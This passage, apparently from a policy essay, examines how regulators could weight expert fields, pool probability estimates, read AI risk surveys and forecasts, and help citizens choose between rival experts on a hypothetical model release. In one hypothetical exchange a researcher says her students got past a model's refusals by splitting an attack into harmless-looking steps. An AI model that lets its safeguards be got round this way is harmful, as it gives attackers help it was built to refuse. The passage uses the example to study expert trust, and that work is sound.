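| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | **1.4** |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **1.5** | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The experts' judgements are the same in every row. Changing only the weights moved the decision from restricted release to full release to no release, so whoever sets the weights makes the political choice.

Restricted release wins under a fairly wide range of weights, including equal ones. It ranks second in every field except biosecurity, so it always scores 1 plus the weight of biosecurity. Holding back beats it only if cybersecurity has more than half of the total weight. Full release beats it only if the combined weight of economics and access is more than half of (1 + the weight of biosecurity), which is 0.6 when biosecurity has a weight of 0.2. A regulator could report this range along with the result, so that people can see whether reasonable disagreement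 about the weights would change the outcome.

When several experts with independent errors answer the same yes-or-no question, the most accurate rule gives each a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now how often that expert is right. An expert who is right 90% of the time then outvotes five colleagues who are right 60% of the time, but not six. These weights measure reliability, but the economists and the security researchers in the release case answer different questions, and all of them could be perfectly reliable. Weighing one field against the other means deciding how much a safer hospital matters compared with cheaper software, which no record of past accuracy can settle.

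The scores also involve choices. A ranking alone doesn't show how strongly experts prefer one option to another, and scoring 2, 1 and 0 treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between second and third. Suppose the cybersecurity experts expect vetting to fail, which would make restricted release almost as dangerous as full release, so they give restricted release 0.2 instead of 1. With the first set of weights, its total falls to 0.88 and holding back wins with 1.0.

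As with criteria for acceptable risk, a regulator that sets the weights in public before it sees the rankings will find it harder to pick weights that give the answer it wants, though the weights could still be wrong.

### Who picks the fields?

Someone has to decide which experts are relevant before consulting them. Lane (2024), a political theorist, asks how one would compare a doctor's expertise with a teacher's in deciding how long schools should stay closed. Appointing only doctors to a panel would already settle part of that question by excluding teachers.

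The choice of fields can also change the result, even when it seems purely administrative. With four equally weighted fields, restricted release beats full release in the example by 1.25 to 1.0. Economics could instead be split into the study of prices and the study of innovation, and access into access for firms and access for the public. If the six fields have equal weight and the new ones rank the options as the old ones did, full release wins by 1.33 to 1.17. The experts' reasons have not changed, but those for full release now count twice.

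No higher expert can decide which fields of expertise are relevant. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2009) review of Ober's book on Athens highlights his point that there is no such thing as expertise in "leadership", only sets of expertise that may bear on running a city. A defender of relevant-expertise aggregation can best reply that the deciding body should choose the fields itself, and that its members should be chosen in a way that gives nobody lasting control. The Athenian Council's membership changed completely every year, so it had no experienced insiders who could control the agenda. A modern body could hear requests to add a field, publish its reasons for any refusal, and check whether a different list of fields would change the result.

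That reply addresses manipulation better than ignorance. Members will not ask for expertise from a field they have never heard of, and the people who could tell them about it may not know that the body is meeting.

### Fields that depend on one another

A weighted sum treats each field's judgement as complete in itself. Suppose the security researchers accept restricted release because they picture strict vetting that takes three months, while the economists accept it because they picture vetting that takes a day. Both fields give the option a respectable score, but no version of it satisfies both. If they had talked, they would have discovered they were scoring different plans.

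Adding up scores also lets a good result in one field make up for a disastrous one in another. A bridge design that is too weak should not pass because it is cheap and beautiful. But if the field "law" has a weight of only 0.1, full release can still win even when the law forbids it.

The scheme has a reasonable answer to each problem. Experts from different fields deliberate before they vote, so they can question one another and split a vague option into precise ones, such as "vetted users, three-month checks" and "vetted users, one-day checks". The Council worked this way, with people from different places solving problems together. The scheme can also require options to meet legal limits and minimum safety standards before anyone scores them. With both changes, though, the discussion about what to put into the final sum matters more than the sum itself.

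### Majorities that contradict themselves

Dividing a decision into parts also creates a difficulty called the discursive dilemma, which Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have studied. Suppose a regulator's three-member board must hold a model back if, and only if, the model gives attackers serious new help and hospitals could not cope with the attacks.

| | Serious new help? | Hospitals unable to cope? | Hold the model back? |
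|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's positions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three members accept each condition for holding the model back, but two of the three vote against holding it back. The developer or a patient could fairly ask what the board believes.

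The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and applying its rule to the results. It would then hold the model back, although Ben and Carla would both have voted against doing so. This procedure is similar to relevant-expertise aggregation, which also takes votes by field.

Voting on the conditions is more accurate than voting directly on the decision in some cases and less accurate in others. Suppose each member is right about each condition 80% of the time and all their errors are independent. If both conditions are true, the board correctly holds the model back 80% of the time when it votes on the conditions, but only 70% of the time when it votes directly. If just one condition is true, the board correctly avoids holding the model back 91% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 93% of the time when it votes directly. Voting on the conditions therefore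 catches more of the dangerous models but raises a few more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a harmful release is much worse than a needless delay.

It also gives members a reason to misreport their beliefs. Ben believes the model would give attackers serious help. If he says it would not, the first condition fails and he gets the decision he wants. Asking members to give reasons in public makes such a vote more awkward to defend but cannot prevent it.

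### What if there is no common interest?

Ober limits his scheme to matters of common interest, and AI oversight may not be one. If the interests of the developer's shareholders and hospital patients simply conflict, there may be no best option for experts to help them find. The weights would then reflect a bargain between the two groups, and calling the result "aggregated expertise" would hide whose interests prevailed.

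In *Demopolis*, Ober (2017) imagines a state whose residents may disagree about religion or liberal values but all want a secure, prosperous and non-tyrannical community. They accept the burdens of governing themselves because they all benefit. Even a shared interest this limited is enough to rule out some options. For example, an AI company's shareholders use hospitals just as other people do, so they too have reason to oppose releasing a model that would probably shut down the power grid.

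A shared desire for security and prosperity doesn't settle the harder cases, because the release decision sets one aim against the other. Two citizens who want both may still disagree about whether cybersecurity should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.6. Ober and Tasioulas note that in Athens, the direct effects of public decisions on the community encouraged citizens with different personal interests to concentrate on the common good. An approaching army has that effect on almost everybody, but a new AI model affects people more unevenly, and often later.

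*The Power of the Multitude* argues that the strongest case for democracy is that elections make it harder for elites to capture the state and abuse their power, and that claims about collective wisdom are often unpersuasive. On this view, an equal vote is worth having even if there is no common interest and the voters are ignorant. The argument allows relevant-expertise aggregation as a way of taking advice, but it gives a reason to watch closely who sets the weights, since a well-organised industry would gain more from influencing those few numbers than from persuading every expert.

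### Ober and Tasioulas on regulating AI

The 2024 white paper applies this outlook to AI. Ober and Tasioulas argue that making "safety" the main heading for AI regulation presents contested ethical and political questions as technical ones. Regulators have to identify the values at stake, interpret them and balance them when they conflict, for example when more safety means less efficiency or fairness. Ober and Tasioulas hold that there is no class of experts on those questions. Legitimate regulation needs an informed public that deliberates and decides, and experts should assist that process without taking it over.

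They complain that technocratic elites conduct most of the debate among themselves, and cite the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where large technology companies were heavily represented alongside government leaders. They also fear a vicious circle in which rule by experts provokes support for authoritarian populists, and populism leads to more calls for rule by experts.

All this supports giving citizens control over the weights in the release example, but its implications are less clear for a question that mixes fact and value. The white paper calls the worry about human extinction "seriously over-hyped" compared with more immediate harms to democracy, work and justice. That claim is partly an ethical judgement, since the paper rejects the utilitarian reasoning behind some of the worry, and partly a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do. By the standard of relevant-expertise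 aggregation, citizens deciding how much weight to give this danger should first hear from people who study those capabilities, including some who disagree with the white paper.

Ober and Tasioulas also think AI could make an Athenian kind of democracy possible in a large country. Software could send local questions to the people they affect most. For larger questions, it could help select a council at random. The council would receive AI-generated expert opinion, deliberate and make recommendations to an assembly open to every affected citizen. In the assembly, AI would act as a "trusted expert" under human supervision. It would give everyone the same information in a form suited to each person, circulate alternative proposals and measure how widely and strongly people supported them.

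The authors see the danger that an elite could monopolise such a system, or that the AI could become the expert that makes the important decisions. Another weakness of their design is that citizens who all receive one curated account will tend to share its mistakes, however many of them vote. Athenians heard rival speakers and could shout down the bad ones. The problem would be worst in a decision about AI oversight, where the company that built the adviser might also be asking for permission to release a model. Several advisers from independent sources, with human experts free to contradict them, would be closer to what the Assembly had.

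## How are experts' estimates combined, and how accurate are they on AI?

A body that judges options field by field needs a usable judgement from each field, but experts in the same field often disagree. In the release case, three security researchers might put the chance of serious misuse at 1%, 10% and 50%. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining such estimates. Its designers have to decide how much the experts may influence one another before they answer, and how much weight to give each answer.

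### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method for forecasting. Martini and Sprenger (2015) describe the process in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*. Experts fill in a questionnaire and comment on their answers, then receive a summary of what the others said and answer again. This continues until they agree, though many organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds. The experts usually stay anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one.

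Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. They note that repeated rounds can remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding. For example, one security researcher may count a day's outage as serious misuse while another counts only deaths. However, experts may also move towards the group's average just because it is the average, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

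The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines experts' estimates without aiming for agreement. Experts first look into the question and privately give a best guess, along with the lowest and highest values they find plausible. They then see one another's answers and discuss the reasons. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, changing the first only if she wants to, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

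Both methods usually count every expert equally, but Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of "seed questions" from the experts' own field. The facilitator knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, in one of Cooke's studies, operators of large technical systems had to estimate the maximum efficiency of a particular gas turbine.

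Experts answer seed questions with ranges, and the facilitator scores the ranges for calibration and informativeness. If a well-calibrated expert gives twenty ranges and is 90% sure of each, about eighteen should contain the true value. Narrower ranges score higher for informativeness, since anyone can be right by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight depends on the two scores multiplied together, and an expert with very poor calibration may get no weight.

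### Is it worth weighting the better experts?

Suppose three analysts estimate how many hospitals an attack would disrupt. None of them is biased, and their errors are independent. One typically misses by 10 hospitals and the other two by 20. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is an analyst's weight and *s*<sub>i</sub> is her typical miss, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

the sum, over all analysts, of *c*<sub>i</sub>² × *s*<sub>i</sub>².

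This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/*s*<sub>i</sub>², which here gives the best analyst four times the weight of each of the others.

| Weights, best analyst first | Typical miss of the weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 10.0 hospitals |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 8.7 hospitals |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 (the best possible) | 8.2 hospitals |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 11.5 hospitals |

Rough weights give most of the gain, but favouring the wrong analyst is worse than treating all three equally. Martini and Sprenger report a general result by Dominik Klein and Sprenger that unequal weights beat equal ones as long as the weights rank the experts correctly and don't exaggerate the differences between them. The result also holds under some kinds of bias and shared error, for example if the better experts' errors are less correlated with everyone else's.

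Identifying the better experts is hard. Martini and Sprenger cite studies that found a substantial gap between group members' actual expertise and how expert they seemed to each other. Groups do better on puzzles such as the code-breaking game Mastermind, where stronger players gain more influence and the group performs about as well as its best member. But a proposed solution to a puzzle is easy to check, which is rarely true of a forecast about AI.

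The evidence on forecasting in general favours equal weights. A 1989 review by Robert Clemen found that equal weighting was accurate for many types of forecast. J. Scott Armstrong later advised using equal weights unless there is strong evidence against them. He also noted that the studies Clemen reviewed did not use domain knowledge, so they are weaker evidence about technical fields, where Cooke's method is meant to help. A fair test of Cooke's method must score the weighted estimates on questions that were not used to set the weights.

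Seed questions also have to resemble the question the experts are consulted on, because an engineer who knows turbines well may know little about how a power station's staff behave in an emergency. Martini and Sprenger see no general way to tell in advance which seed questions are good, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to weight experts unequally. They add that an interest group could choose seed questions that favour the experts it likes. A regulator that uses Cooke's method should therefore not let the AI developer write the seed questions.

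### How the pooling rule changes the answer

The three security researchers' estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% have a mean of about 20% and a median of 10%. A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the estimates become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or about 9%.

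These differences could decide the release case. One of the regulator's board members thought a harmful release was nine times as bad as a needless delay, so he would hold the model back if the chance of serious misuse was above 10%. He would hold it back if he used the mean, release it if he used the pooled odds, and be undecided if he used the median.

Two published sets of forecasts show the same effect. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, combined four estimates of the chance of a third world war. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

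| Estimates | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release case: 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| World war: 10%, 10%, 12%, 40% | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| AI catastrophe: 0.12%, 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |

(The last row treats each group as a single forecaster.)

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while pooled odds depend heavily on very low ones. If the researcher who said 1% had said 0.01% instead, the mean would barely move, but the pooled odds would fall from 9% to about 2%. A single answer of 0% would bring the pooled figure down to zero. This sensitivity to low estimates is a serious weakness when the subject is a rare disaster, because few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

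An advantage of pooling odds is that the result is the same whether the regulator combines the estimates before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose a further test makes serious misuse look more likely, and all three researchers agree that it multiplies the odds by nine. Their estimates rise to about 8%, 50% and 90%, with a mean of 49%. If the regulator had averaged the original estimates and then applied the new evidence, it would have got 70%. Pooling the odds gives 48% in either order.

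Taking the mean can also misrepresent experts' views on linked questions. Suppose two experts agree that a model's two safeguards would fail independently. One puts the chance of failure at 10% for each safeguard, and the other at 50%. Their estimates of the chance that both fail are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But the average estimate for each safeguard is 30%, and if the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 30% of 30%, or 9%. The averages therefore imply that the failures are not independent, although both experts think they are.

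No rule for combining estimates avoids every difficulty. The mean makes sense if the regulator thinks one expert is right but has no idea which. Pooling the odds makes sense if the experts broadly agree about how the danger would arise and their estimates differ because of many small errors of judgement. A regulator should choose the rule before it sees the estimates, for the same reason that it should set its criteria for acceptable risk beforehand.

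### Why publish the spread?

Three estimates of 10% have the same median as estimates of 1%, 10% and 50%. In the second case, the regulator needs to find out what the researchers disagree about, because one more test might settle it.

Samotsvety published its combined figure of 15% along with the range of its forecasts and the forecasters' comments. The comments show that some of the disagreement was about the chance of a war between the US and China. One forecaster started from a prediction site's estimate of 10% by 2035, while another thought such a war more likely than not within ten years. Readers who have their own view of that risk can adjust the combined figure.

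The margin of error around a panel's average does not measure how much its members disagree. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a mean probability of 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A large panel can have a narrow interval even if its members disagree widely.

### What AI researchers expect

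The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

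On average, these researchers gave an 18.3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust.

The wording matters because the question covers more than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how, after the 2023 survey, news outlets ran headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of a future where people survive but no longer control their own affairs.

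Answers about dates are even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. In its previous survey, the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

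Researchers also answer differently when the question doesn't suggest a danger to them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, and existential risk did not feature prominently in the answers. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher may think of fraud and job losses first and still say 10% when asked about extinction.

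Interviews can show the reasoning behind experts' estimates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than researchers at frontier companies did. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they may also have more reason to believe in their employer's plans, and the interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

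In some surveys, experts judge what should be done about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. These answers mix fact and value, as does a judgement that a model is "safe".

### Twenty-four risks over five years

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030, a much nearer future than AI Impacts asked about. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. With practical safeguards in place, five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed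 above 5%.

These figures use a much broader definition of catastrophe than the ones about extinction, which makes them look far more alarming. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 times the death threshold used by Saeri and colleagues. Someone could give a 20% chance to the smaller catastrophe and 0.1% to the larger without contradicting themselves.

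The researchers also warn that their percentages summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. A law that required action whenever an expert panel's average passed 10% would therefore give great power to whoever wrote the definitions.

### Long and short timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about once a month. The panel began with 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the April and May 2026 round, which included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

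The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

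The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems overtake human AI researchers in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that members of the group moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A system could take over most AI research years before it was better than nearly all lawyers, accountants and counsellors at their jobs. The institute's definition also requires the system to be affordable, on sale and able to convince most of a panel. But some of the disagreement is real. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems that do AI research to speed up progress, which would shorten the wait between the two milestones. A regulator should therefore ask both groups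 about the same event, such as the first model that can run a cyberattack on a hospital network without human help.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* observes that a group's forecast may change only because different people are forecasting. AI Impacts surveys a new sample in each round, so this could explain part of the shift from 2061 to 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute could check for this effect because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They predicted the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a small change that new members could not have caused.

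The Forecasting Research Institute initially announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

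### Forecasts that have come due

Most of these forecasts concern events decades away, but some shorter-term ones can already be checked, and forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, though the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the domain experts 8.6%.

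The newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

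The panel also forecast how long the tasks that AI can handle would be by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the way from 1.5 hours to the median forecast for December.

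A single unexpectedly fast advance in AI could have caused all of these misses, so they are weaker evidence about the forecasters than the same number of errors on unrelated subjects would be. Still, the forecasters underestimated progress each time, so a regulator that receives a forecast of what models will be able to do next year has good reason to prepare for more capable models than the forecast describes.

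### From benchmarks to catastrophes

In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about the mathematics olympiad. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. The olympiad result does not establish that the experts are closer to the truth about catastrophes too.

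A record of forecasting benchmarks is not enough to support that conclusion. Benchmark forecasts predict what a model can do, but a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one, whether safeguards and defenders stop them, and how governments respond to earlier accidents. Someone who has learned to predict test scores may have no special knowledge of these. Faster progress also helps defenders, so forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities do not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Judging forecasts of catastrophe by accuracy on benchmarks is a severe form of the extrapolation problem with Cooke's seed questions.

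Experience also won't soon show whose estimates of rare catastrophes are right. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years and another gives 10%. The first then gives a 99% chance of ten safe years and the second gives 90%. If the ten years pass safely, the evidence favours the first expert by only 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A regulator that acts on a warning may also never learn whether the warning was right, as with ostracism in Athens. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

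Elicitation is more useful for the steps that lead to a catastrophe, because people can check many of those estimates within a year or two. A regulator could ask how often a model will succeed at realistic attacks, how many criminals will misuse it in its first six months, and how quickly hospitals will fix a flaw once they know about it. It could also ask experts, before anyone runs a test, what they would conclude from a given result. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress would speed up in several hypothetical situations. The regulator could later compare each expert's answers with what happened and give the more accurate experts more weight on similar questions.

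## Can citizens tell which experts to trust?

Citizens who hear from experts before they vote need a way to decide whom to believe when the experts disagree. Laypeople rely on experts largely because they can't check the reasoning themselves, which seems to leave them with nothing to go on. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how laypeople in this position should choose between rival experts.

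According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a layperson can either assess the issue herself or assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman chose the second approach because training gives experts such a large advantage on the issue itself. He suggested five indirect signs of an expert's reliability: how well her arguments survive a rival's challenge, whether other experts agree, her credentials, any interests that might bias her, and her track record. His example of a track record is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. Most people can't follow the calculation, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens at the predicted time.

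The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took a similar approach to defending democratic control of technical policy in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that citizens need not assess the research themselves, provided they can reliably judge what trustworthy experts agree on. She tested her criteria for making this judgement on the claim that humans are warming the climate, and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could apply them easily. Yet surveys showed a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so many people who could have applied the criteria apparently had not.

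### Two experts on the release decision

Suppose a citizen hears two experts on the invented release case. Dana, a university security researcher, puts the chance of serious misuse at 20% and wants the regulator to hold the model back. Erik worked on the developer's safety team for four years and still owns shares in the company. He puts the chance at 2% and favours release.

Erik says that the model refused every harmful request in the company's tests. Dana replies that her students got past the refusals in two days by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. If Erik only repeats his test results, a citizen who doesn't understand the attack can still notice that he hasn't answered Dana. How experts respond to challenges is therefore one of the more useful signs of whom to trust about AI. But a good debater can look right when he is wrong, and Erik may have a good answer that he has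 promised the company he will keep secret.

Agreement among other experts helps less. In Anderson's example, there was a consensus that citizens could find, but AI researchers don't agree on the chance of a catastrophe. Even if most specialists sided with Erik, they might all be relying on the developer's tests. Experts also sometimes hide their disagreements. Moore (2020) notes in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that economists, for instance, have admitted in private to doubts about trade policy that they would not express in public.

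Dana and Erik both have doctorates, so their credentials mainly show that neither is a fraud. No profession licenses people to judge whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Erik's experience of building safeguards gives citizens some reason to trust his view on whether they will work, but little reason to trust his view on how a hospital would cope if they failed.

Erik's shares are a reason for caution, and Dana may have interests too, such as a grant from a group that campaigns for slower AI development. Ignoring everyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, so it makes more sense to ask what each expert would probably have said regardless of the truth. Suppose Erik calls a model safe 95% of the time when it is safe, and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. If he calls a model safe, the odds that it is safe rise by a factor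 of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If he calls it dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous rise by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8. A warning from someone who would profit from the release therefore deserves far more weight than a reassurance from the same person.

A long enough track record would be the best sign of which experts to trust. Suppose one expert is right about 80% of yes-or-no forecasts and another about 60%. After five forecasts each, the better expert is ahead only 64% of the time, tied 21% of the time and behind 14% of the time. After fifty, the better expert is ahead about 98% of the time. Few people have made fifty checkable forecasts about the misuse of AI models, and an expert who forecasts benchmark results well may not forecast catastrophes well.

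A regulator could make some of these signs easier to read. Moore cites the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who argue that people have more reason to trust a speaker who has gone to great effort to form a judgement, would be penalised for lying, and is watched by others. The regulator could require Dana and Erik to disclose their funding and shareholdings, punish false statements, and keep a public file of their forecasts. It could also release Erik from his promise of secrecy for the hearing.

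### Passing a vote to someone better informed

Even if citizens can identify the better experts, they must still decide how far to defer to them. Liquid democracy lets each voter decide, on every issue, whether to vote herself or pass her vote to someone else. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make this choice.

The first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students, in groups of 5 with one expert or groups of 15 with three. A computer put a prize in a green or a purple box, and everyone gained if the group's majority picked the right box. Each participant privately received a hint and the probability that it was correct. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for the others. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or pass their vote to an expert, whom the computer chose at random. In others,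 they could vote or abstain.

The researchers calculated how often each group would be right if its members used these options as well as possible:

| Group | Everyone votes | Some delegate | Some abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

Delegation helps only if people use it sparingly. In the group of five, non-experts should delegate only if their own hint is less than about 54% reliable, which happens about a fifth of the time. If all of them delegate, the expert decides alone and the group is right only 70% of the time, less often than if everyone had voted.

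Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as is optimal under the theory. Groups tended to do slightly worse when members could delegate than under ordinary voting, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, partly because the two methods usually gave the same answer.

To compare the two methods more clearly, the researchers used the participants' recorded choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at decisions where the methods disagreed. Ordinary voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulations with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. This is some evidence against delegation, but it isn't strong.

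A second experiment left out the exact probabilities, since real voters have only a vague idea of how reliable they and the experts are. In each round, 550 participants recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second. A few dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and participants had to say which way the few were going. The experts were the participants who scored in the top fifth on recent rounds. Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained. In simulations based on these data, ordinary voting beat delegation 87% of the time for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for a group of 125.

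Participants in the dots experiment judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. Mooers and colleagues also suspect that participants deciding whether to delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are making the same choice. Each decision to delegate can seem sensible even when the group ends up relying on one or two people.

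The results may not apply when experts know far more than everyone else, as is probably the case for some technical questions about AI. Less accurate voters can then outvote an expert who would do better alone, so all of them should delegate to the expert. Participants in the experiments were also correctly told who the experts were, so the experiments tested how much people defer, not whether they can identify the right expert.

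An earlier experiment, described by Mooers and colleagues, is more relevant to finding the right person. In groups whose members knew one another, people chose their own delegates for general-knowledge questions, and votes tended to pass from less competent members to more competent ones. The sample was small, and delegation didn't significantly increase the number of correct answers. But the pattern of delegation fits Ober's account of the Athenian Council, whose members had a year to learn whom to ask about what.

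Theoretical work is more favourable to delegation. Mooers and colleagues prove that in their model, some pattern of delegation always beats having everyone vote, as long as the group has at least two non-experts. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) adds partisans, who back one side whatever the facts. Delegation can still help, even if voters can't tell who the partisans are. But these results show only that a good pattern exists. Dhillon and colleagues find that delegation also creates bad patterns, in which too many votes go to a few people. This happened when Germany's Pirate Party tried liquid democracy and a few "celebrities" collected large numbers of votes.

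Dhillon and colleagues also identify a case in which voters can find the good pattern fairly easily. If everyone knows how well informed the others are and which side they favour, and at least one non-partisan voter is sufficiently well informed, the others can work out that they should delegate to that voter. The release case doesn't meet the first condition, because a citizen choosing between Dana and Erik doesn't know which is better informed or whether either is a partisan.

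### Three ways to question experts

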